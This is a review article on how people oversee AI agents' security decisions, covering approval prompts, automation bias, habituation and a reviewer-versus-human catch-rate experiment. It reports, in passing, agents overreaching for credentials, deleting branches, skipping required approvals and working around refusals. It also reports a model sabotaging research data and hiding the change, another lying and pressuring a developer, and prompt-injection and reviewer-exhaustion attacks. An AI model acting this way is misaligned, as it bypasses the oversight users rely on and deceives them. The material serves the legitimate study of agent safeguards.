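# Human oversight of AI agents' security decisions

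## Background: AI agents, security decisions and the people who oversee them

Human oversight of AI agents' security decisions means letting people allow, block or limit an agent's actions that could harm data or computer systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent can delete a file before the user has a chance to object. People oversee an agent by answering its requests for approval, writing rules in advance, restricting which parts of the computer it can access, or having another program check its actions. Most of the published evidence on how well this works dates from 2026 and concerns coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. The results may not apply to agents that handle purchases or patient records,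 which have different users and risks.

### From a request to an action

An AI agent has at its core a language model, which only produces text, and a program around the model that turns some of that text into action. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its inputs. For example, a call might name the command line and give the exact command to run. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or finishes with an answer, and one request can take dozens of these rounds. Nothing happens outside the model until the program carries out a call, so the natural point for a check is just before that. The program can compare the call with a stored rule, pass it to a second model, or stop and ask the user.

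Security specialists want to protect three properties of data and systems: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read them), integrity (nobody alters them wrongly) and availability (they are there when people need them). A security decision is a choice to allow, block or limit an action, and a tool call raises one when it could damage any of these properties. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that popular coding agents now routinely make such calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes cases from an internal incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to restructure a live production database.

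In a more ordinary case from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says the command was blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. No attacker was involved and the command was a normal one for a programmer to run, so whether it was right depended on what the user had meant.

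### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overreach, which the company calls overeager behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent in the log hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials instead of asking for permission. The second is an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach, for example when the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result to divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Finally, a misaligned model may pursue a goal of its own.

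These causes overlap in practice. The branch deletion is logged as overreach, yet it began with a misreading of the request, which sounds like an honest mistake. The label matters less to the user than the clues on the screen. Overreach is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. An injected action often has nothing to do with the task, which should make it easier to notice, but a careful attacker can make it look like part of the task. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) imagines a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before it runs the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach, but the user would see a routine set-up command.

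Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it tested every new model for misalignment but did not see the problem in practice. That statement looks weaker now. In experiments Anthropic published in the summer of 2026, models interfered with AI research they objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote zeros over data that a training process needed, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

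Other incidents from that summer are harder to classify. Semafor reported that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to press a developer into accepting it, and then lied about its purpose. The institute had given the agents an offensive hacking task, so the behaviour looks more like extreme overreach than the pursuit of a private goal. Either way, nobody had specifically authorised the actions, as IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses.

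### How closely a person is involved

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for a person's position. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews overall performance afterwards. In the branch case, a user in the loop sees the delete command and can refuse it. A user on the loop has to notice the coming deletion in the moments after the agent lists the branches and before it deletes them. A user over the loop learns of the loss from a log or a colleague, and can only change the arrangements for next time. Prior approval is therefore most valuable when an action is irreversible.

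As people gain experience, they shift partly from being in the loop to being on the loop. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements of agents in use suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five roles and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea machines.

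| Role of the user | Who leads | What the user can do | In the branch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Direct every action | The user picks the branches and asks for the command |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together | Edit the plan, take over at any time | The user strikes the server's branches from a draft list |
| Consultant | The agent, with advice from the user | Comment, pause the agent, request changes | The agent asks which branches count as old |
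| Approver | The agent | Supply credentials, resolve blockages, sign off consequential actions | The agent picks the branches and asks for a yes or no |
| Observer | The agent alone | Read logs, use an emergency off-switch | The user reads about the deletion |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency but high autonomy. Developers therefore have two independent security controls, taking tools away from the agent and making it consult the user more often.

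Most of the problems in Feng and colleagues' scheme involve the approver role. A user who hears from the agent only occasionally may disengage and approve requests without much scrutiny, which a misaligned agent could gradually exploit. The agent also has to recognize which actions are consequential enough to raise with the user. If it treated deleting server branches as routine cleanup, it would never ask the user about it.

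### What earlier research on automation found

Psychologists and engineers studied disengaged supervisors long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and flight decks where a machine ran the process and a person stood by in case something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they could not automate. Operators lose skill without practice, yet an emergency requires more skill than usual. They also lose track of the current state of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds must make decisions with very little information.

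Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. The most serious irony arises when a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator then has no good standard by which to check those decisions, and Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task". The paper's argument rests on earlier studies and plant experience rather than an experiment, and some parts apply to AI agents better than others. The half-hour limit applies to someone who watches an agent continuously, whereas a programmer who turns from other work to answer an approval request is more like an operator who must step in without having followed the process.

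*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation. An agent's proposed command works much like a recommendation, so a person who approved the branch deletion because the agent proposed it would be making a commission error.

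The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and still fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The AI product was fake and often wrong, so the exact figures are a poor guide to real clinics. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

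*Habituation* is the fall in attention that comes with repeated exposure to the same warning, and it does not depend on trusting the machine. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

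*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how this affects behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students chose and installed phone apps, with instructions to refuse any app that asked for certain risky permissions, such as the right to delete photos. Average refusal of the risky apps fell from 87 to 64 per cent. Some attention returned after a day's rest, and warnings that kept changing their appearance slowed the decline.

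The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of those warnings were risky. According to Wang and colleagues, a single coding request can produce dozens of approval requests, and nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless. Both differences suggest that habituation should be worse with agents, although programmers know more about their commands than students know about an unfamiliar app.

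### What products use, and the case for keeping people

Agent developers have nonetheless built their safeguards largely around the user. Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026 and sorted the ways people take part in security decisions into five categories. Many products combine several of these categories.

| Mechanism | Papers | Products (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
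|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: limits on the files, tools, networks and accounts open to the agent | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Approval: the agent pauses and asks before an action | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy: written rules on what the agent may do | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Data labels: marks that show which data or tools the agent may trust | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent checks: automatic comparison of each action with the user's request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

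The researchers relied on public documentation for the products, so they may have missed undisclosed mechanisms. Their finding that no product checks intent was debatable even in April, because a month earlier Anthropic had described an automatic reviewer in Claude Code that reads the user's messages and judges whether they authorise each action. Wang and colleagues list Claude Code under scope, approval and policy only. Their finding that no product uses data labels seems more reliable. The burden on users does not fully explain this absence, since products had not adopted even the versions that need little labelling.

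Wang and colleagues argue from this survey that people are indispensable to agent security because the user's intent can come only from the user. They call humans the "only available ground-truth oracle" for whether an action serves the user's goals, and they give five reasons.

- Requests make a poor standard. "Fix this bug" leaves too much open for any checker to apply.
- Some of what a checker would need is simply missing from the request, and a better model cannot supply it. In one experiment that they cite, agents that could ask clarifying questions did up to 74 per cent better than agents that could not.
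- A model that guards an agent is open to the same prompt injection as the agent.
- A direct rule leaves less to guess. A program can enforce "read only files in this project" exactly, whereas a model that must judge whether the system's password file is relevant to a bug has to infer what the user would want.
- The makers of 21 products, working independently, all kept people involved.

Wang and colleagues argue that people will still be needed as models improve, because greater capability does not eliminate the problem of missing information or the weakness of using one model to guard another.

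The argument from missing information is the strongest of these, and it also answers part of Bainbridge's worry. The user may be a worse programmer than the agent but still know, as the agent does not, whether "old branches" included the ones on the server. This supports getting the information from the user at some point, but asking at the start which branches to delete would do that better than asking for approval of a finished command. A user can also know what they meant without knowing the consequences of the command, or having the right to accept them on behalf of a colleague whose work is on the server.

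The risk of attack is an argument both for and against human review, because attackers can also target the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points to Google DeepMind research on attacks that wear the reviewer out with requests or present a harmless-looking summary. The argument from industry practice has weakened since August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that automatic review would become the standard setting, citing a test in which people caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

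Wang and colleagues argue that the user holds knowledge that nothing else can supply. But they also write that frequent requests turn users into "OK-button machines", and they find no mechanism that combines a low burden on the user with a strong guarantee of security. The following sections test their claim by examining how often people use that knowledge when an agent stops to ask, and how far rules, labels and other models can make security decisions without them.

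## How an agent asks a person for approval

Before an action runs, an approval request lets the user supply knowledge that, according to Wang and colleagues, only the user has. How much of that knowledge reaches the agent depends on when the request arrives, what it shows and which answers it accepts.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches in Manual mode, where it asks for approval before most commands and file edits. The model writes a tool call containing a command that deletes branches from the server. Before running it, Claude Code checks for stored rules that allow or forbid the call, then applies the current mode. If neither the rules nor the mode decides whether the call can run, Claude Code passes it to a function that asks the user for approval. Anthropic explains that this function receives the tool's name and inputs,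 in this case the command-line tool and the exact delete command. The agent can also use the function to ask the user a question.

The call then waits. If the user allows it, the program runs the command and the model receives the result. If the user refuses, the command does not run. The model receives the refusal, with any reason the user gave, and may change its approach.

The program has to enforce this pause, because a model that is only told to ask may not. OpenAI optimises its main coding agent to complete the user's task, and acknowledges that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in its coding agent, Codex. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop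 and ask, and the sandbox still restricts an agent that fails to do so.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the Claude chatbot could skip an approval step that the user had turned on. They set its permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked it to write an email. It created the draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call marked as needing no approval. When they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and Michael and Roesner could not inspect the code to see what had made the decision. An unsent draft does little harm, but the setting was supposed to make the chatbot ask first, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool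 altogether.

In case nobody answers a request, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends setting a time limit, then asking a second reviewer or a manager, and typically blocking the action if no one responds. In sample code from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an unanswered expense claim triggers a reminder after 4 hours, goes to a manager after 24 hours and produces an error if the request expires after seven days. Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't wait for an answer when a program runs it unattended in Manual mode, and denies any call that needs approval unless a stored rule or another program approves it.

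Immediately refusing to let the agent delete the old branches does almost no harm, since the user can delete them next week. Blocking an agent halfway through a change is less clearly safe, for example when it has moved half of a database and needs permission to move the rest. An agent should therefore request approval for a set of dependent steps before it starts the first one.

### What the user approves, and what prompts the request

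Products differ in how much one answer covers. Claude Code's Manual mode asks about individual commands and edits, but Claude Code can also ask the user to approve an entire plan. Letta, a platform for building agents, lets an application ask about a change to a file. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asks for permission to delete files in a folder, so one answer covers many later actions. Approving a single command can also have many effects. The delete command in the branch case removes every branch that matches a search pattern.

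Agents often ask for approval when an action would cross a set boundary. With its usual settings, Codex asks before it edits files outside the working folder or runs a command that needs the network. A program can easily enforce such boundaries, but they only roughly match how harmful an action is. Deleting a branch on the server needs the network, and deleting a local one changes a folder that Codex protects, so both should lead to a request even though only the first affects colleagues. Codex also asks before using a connected app's tool that is labeled "destructive", but this works only if the tool's maker has applied the label.

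AWS instead recommends requiring approval based on an action's risk. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Unusual timing or frequency can also raise the risk. Because untrusted content can influence what an agent asks for, AWS wants fixed rules, not a model that has read the same content, to ultimately determine which actions need a person's approval.

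Neither kind of trigger responds to a vague instruction. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a test for that. An agent may act on an ambiguous request only if each claim behind the request reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

- What the agent has observed settles the claim. For example, a complete search finds only one reservation that the user could have meant.
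- The user has answered the question or explicitly authorised the action as it stands.
- The agent has told the user about the claim while the action can still be undone.

In the branch case, the doubtful assumption is that the user meant the server's branches as well as the local ones. Listing the branches cannot settle this, and Anthropic considered the deletion irreversible, so the agent has to ask first instead of telling the user afterwards. This depends on the agent noticing the assumption, and a program cannot check for doubtful assumptions as easily as it checks for network access.

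### Which answers the user can give, and what the user sees

A plain yes or no works badly when the user objects to part of an action. A programmer who wants to keep two branches out of fourteen must refuse the whole command. Anthropic lists six possible answers for applications built on its agent software:

- approve the action;
- approve it with changes, such as a narrower list of branches;
- approve it and remember the answer by storing an allow rule;
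- refuse and give a reason;
- refuse and suggest an alternative;
- give the agent a completely new instruction.

An approval prompt can include options that cover more than the action in question. When Claude Code asks whether to run a shell command, one option approves the command and also switches the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews later actions in the user's place. A programmer hurrying to approve one deletion can therefore also change how everything after it is supervised.

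Showing the raw command is accurate because it is what will run, but a command built around a search pattern does not tell the user which branches match. For file edits, Letta can show a preview of the proposed changes and the path that triggered the check. Codex attaches a risk level to requests that its automatic reviewer handles, and assesses whether the user authorised the action. A risk label saves reading but can lead the user to rely on it. AWS warns that showing only the proposed action makes review a formality, and recommends adding the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the main points highlighted.

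People read selectively, so it matters where a permission request puts information. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 32 per cent said they check which file a request names, and 25 per cent said they focus on the command or title. The branch command doesn't name a file. A user with either habit would see a familiar git command and a pattern, but would miss the number of branches and that they are on a shared server.

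### Every step, the whole plan, or chosen points

If an agent asks for approval at every step, the user can see each exact action just before it happens. However, the user is interrupted dozens of times, and each request shows a small piece of the task without the context that would reveal a wrong direction.

Plan approval moves the decision earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore, then writes a proposal without editing the source code. The user can edit the plan, send it back for more work, or accept it and choose whether to approve the later edits one by one. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the same arrangement in its coding agent for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises against it for obvious bug fixes. Plan review is a good time to settle whether "old branches" includes branches on the server, but the user can't properly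 check the deletion itself from a line such as "remove stale branches", which doesn't list the branches to be deleted. The agent may also depart from the plan.

In a third arrangement, the user checks the work at a few chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of those points as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on multi-step tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end, the usual arrangement in the general-purpose agents the researchers reviewed. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. In one case, the activity list recorded a click on 4 July while the screen showed 9 July.

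When the result was wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built their model on this sequence of confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing. Suppose the user last confirmed the work after step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. The expected time still needed to finish the task is

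$$T(i,j)=c_j+P_{ij}V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}F_{im}\left[\sum_{k=i+1}^{m}d_k+r_m+\sum_{k=m}^{j}e_k+V(m-1)\right]$$

The first term, *c<sub>j</sub>*, is the time the check takes. *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that every step since the last check was correct, and *V(j)* is the shortest expected time from there to the end. The sum covers the cases in which at least one step was wrong. *F<sub>im</sub>* is the probability that the first error came at step *m*. The user then inspects each step up to *m* (*d*) and explains the correction (*r*), the agent redoes the steps from *m* to *j* (*e*), and the process continues from the last correct step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and, for each starting point, picks the next check that minimises *T*.

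More frequent checks reduce the work wasted when an error occurs, but they take time even when there is no error. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70 per cent chance of being correct. At 99 per cent, it scheduled a single check at the end. Checks were closer together around unreliable steps and further apart when each check took longer.

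To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did each type of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which people completed about 29 per cent faster. Tasks with errors in the middle were about 2 per cent faster, and the extra checks made tasks with late errors 4.5 per cent slower.

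These results support checking early in a long task, but they offer little evidence about approval of each step, which the experiment did not include. The exact placement of checks may also matter less than their number. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at their best frequency.

The model is harder to apply to security decisions. Its checks come after the agent has acted, and it assumes the agent can redo faulty work. A check after step *j* is no use if step *j* deleted the only copy of a colleague's branch. The model also assumes a user who inspects an error will recognise it, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials. Because the model considers only time, a very reliable agent would get one check at the end, however much damage a rare mistake could do. Zhou and colleagues suggest including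 factors other than time and making checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's accuracy.

### What researchers propose and what products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to keep the user's effort low, eleven express permissions in a formal notation with precise meaning, and twelve enforce permissions either through ordinary code that does not depend on a model's judgement or by asking the user. None fully achieves all three aims. Only three rely on asking the user during a task. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026, and four of them asked the user during a task at least some of the time.

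| Product | How it asked for permission | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, blocked | Created a draft without asking under "needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to a folder | Older sessions kept the access, and the user could not withdraw it within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that a permission covered | No way to approve anything in advance |
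| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional automatic review | Automatic review applied to every tool in the session or to none |

Michael and Roesner conclude that products often make users choose between constant requests and a model whose decisions they can barely see or control. They assessed the products through hands-on trials of closed software that changes quickly, so individual entries may already be out of date. Their criticism of the academic proposals is more likely to last. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, whereas most of the commercial products do. A user who approves access to the server for one clean-up would want to be able to withdraw it afterward.

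### Writing a better request

Based on their interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether the user can undo the action, and how. Deleting a file that a backup can restore is a different decision from deleting the only copy, even if the command is identical. They would reserve stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

They also want systems to separate what an agent is permitted to do from what the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, without breaking any access rule. In the branch case, the agent's login may well allow it to delete anything on the server, so a request that reports only "you have permission to do this" leaves out whether the user intended the deletion.

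Refusals raise a similar problem. Another interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued the work another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to refuse either one action or an entire approach. For example, a user might reject a badly written command for deleting branches but still want the branches deleted, or might want the agent to leave a server alone whatever method it finds. The first refusal is easy to enforce because the program does not run the command. To enforce the second, something has to recognise other actions that would have the same result, or the user has to withdraw the agent's access to the server.

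The table applies this advice to the old branches, with invented details.

| Part of the request | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A git command containing a search pattern | Delete these 14 branches from the shared server, with their names listed |
| Intention | "Clean up old branches" | The instruction did not mention the server; "old" here means unchanged for 90 days |
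| Consequences | None stated | Colleagues created six of the branches; three have no known copy elsewhere, so the agent could not restore them |
| Answers | Yes or no | Delete all 14; choose from the list; delete only local branches; refuse this command; leave the server alone for the whole task |

The better request gives the user the facts needed to notice a mistake, and its answer options let the user correct the mistake without starting again. It also takes longer to read, which would be hard to justify for every routine command. Salerno and colleagues did not build or test such requests, and they relied on volunteers' reports of their own habits, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

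An early question about the server would take even less effort, but the agent is less likely to ask one in auto mode, now Claude Code's default. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them.

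## How carefully people review agents' requests

A better request helps only if the user reads it before answering. The most direct test of whether users do is the experiment Anthropic cited in August 2026 when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automatic reviewer on the same commands.

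The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The automatic reviewer blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
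| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the reviewer's would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have required a person to answer every request.

The two checks also tended to fail on the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore overestimate the protection from using both.

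These numbers are a reason not to ask a person to recheck everything the reviewer lets through. They are weaker evidence about a person who sees only a few doubtful cases, because the testers answered a stream of mostly routine requests. Someone who gets three requests a day might read them more closely, but automation bias might lead someone to read a command less closely once a machine has cleared it. Because the estimate rests on only 116 commands, the true share that people would catch could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 11 per cent.

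Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer's catch rate stayed level. The testers' decline looks like habituation, and it is proportionally much larger than the one Vance and colleagues found among students who were installing phone apps and knew in advance which permissions to refuse.

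However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, part of the decline could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests in a session. With one command per tester, it is also unclear whether everyone catches some dangerous commands or a few careful people catch most of them. If it is a careful few, an employer could give them the riskiest work.

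The comparison with the automatic reviewer is also incomplete because Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The result shows that testers missed most dangerous commands, but a fair comparison would also need to count the harmless work that the testers and the automatic reviewer each stopped.

### Would people do better on their own work?

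The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they could not lose any of their own code or data through a mistake. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that people are more careful when their own information is at risk. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of connection warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot verify a website's identity. In one of these, a 2007 experiment with 57 people, 53 per cent of all participants ignored the warning and continued to a bank's website. Among those who used their own passwords instead of invented ones, 36 per cent did.

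Laboratory studies of older versions of the Firefox browser's connection warning found that 55 to 80 per cent of people continued past it, but Akhawe and Felt measured 33 per cent in ordinary use. Mozilla had changed the wording in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap, but Akhawe and Felt attribute some of it to the laboratory setting. In one laboratory study, more than 40 per cent of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. People reviewing commands on their own machines, rather than in a laboratory, may likewise catch more than 13.6 per cent.

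Other features of the experiment probably made the dangerous command easier to catch. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually encourages care. The command was also clearly dangerous, and because the researchers had swapped it in, it did not have to fit the tester's task. An overreaching agent's requests are less conspicuous. The command to delete old branches, for example, looked like routine work. However, the owner of that project might know which branches colleagues still needed, which a tester in an unfamiliar project would not. Nobody has measured how large these opposing effects are for agents.

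Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review.

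These users did have something to lose, so one objection to the experiment doesn't apply to this comparison. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so 6.3 per cent is far from the rate of serious harm in ordinary use. The production figures support the experiment's general conclusion, but they can't replace its estimate of how often people catch a dangerous command.

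### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see, and Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex. But users refuse 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Let *b* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of requests that a user approves is

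$$A=b(1-c)+(1-b)(1-f)$$

Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, and that users refuse 3 per cent of harmless requests, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. A user who catches every dangerous request approves 96.90 per cent of all requests. A user who catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, approves 96.99 per cent. Both figures round to 97 per cent, so the approval rate does not show how well a user catches dangerous requests.

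Dangerous actions by AI agents seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through the interface that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, and an irreversible action may be what the user wants, such as sending an email to a customer.

The refusal rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything. But a plan contains many more choices that a user might dislike than a request to run one command does, and refusing a plan often just means asking for a revision. People could therefore refuse far more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

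The 97 per cent also excludes actions that users have allowed to run without asking them. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming tool such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

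If allow rules mainly remove routine requests, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, which makes approving 97 per cent of them a little more worrying. The rules are stronger evidence of how users feel about approval requests, since writing one takes deliberate effort, but they don't show that a user has judged every matching command to be safe.

### What developers say about their own reviewing

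Approval rates don't show how closely people review requests, but researchers can ask them in surveys. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how often the developers approved each of seven kinds of action without close review, and 64 per cent said they often did so for at least one kind.

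About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote. Of these, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The 61 per cent figure includes developers who were careless about one kind of action but strict about the other six. The share of all respondents who often approved a particular kind of action without close review was lower, ranging from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Quick approval may be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action.

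Wu and colleagues offer a plausible reason why developers who review code carefully might not review an agent's actions as carefully. A developer can read finished code, test it and come back to it later. An approval request interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict the effects of an action before it happens. Those effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent can read a password file while fixing a bug and still produce a good fix.

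Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Diffs may give developers something concrete to check before they approve, or people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful. The survey does not show which explanation is correct.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to review requests less carefully. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how tired of requests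 they became. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

The survey gives reason to doubt that telling people about incidents will be enough to make them read requests. It does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because all the answers come from one point in time. Some respondents may be more willing than others to admit both to having seen problems and to having skipped checks. Developers who know the risks may also rely more on watching the agent than on answering its requests.

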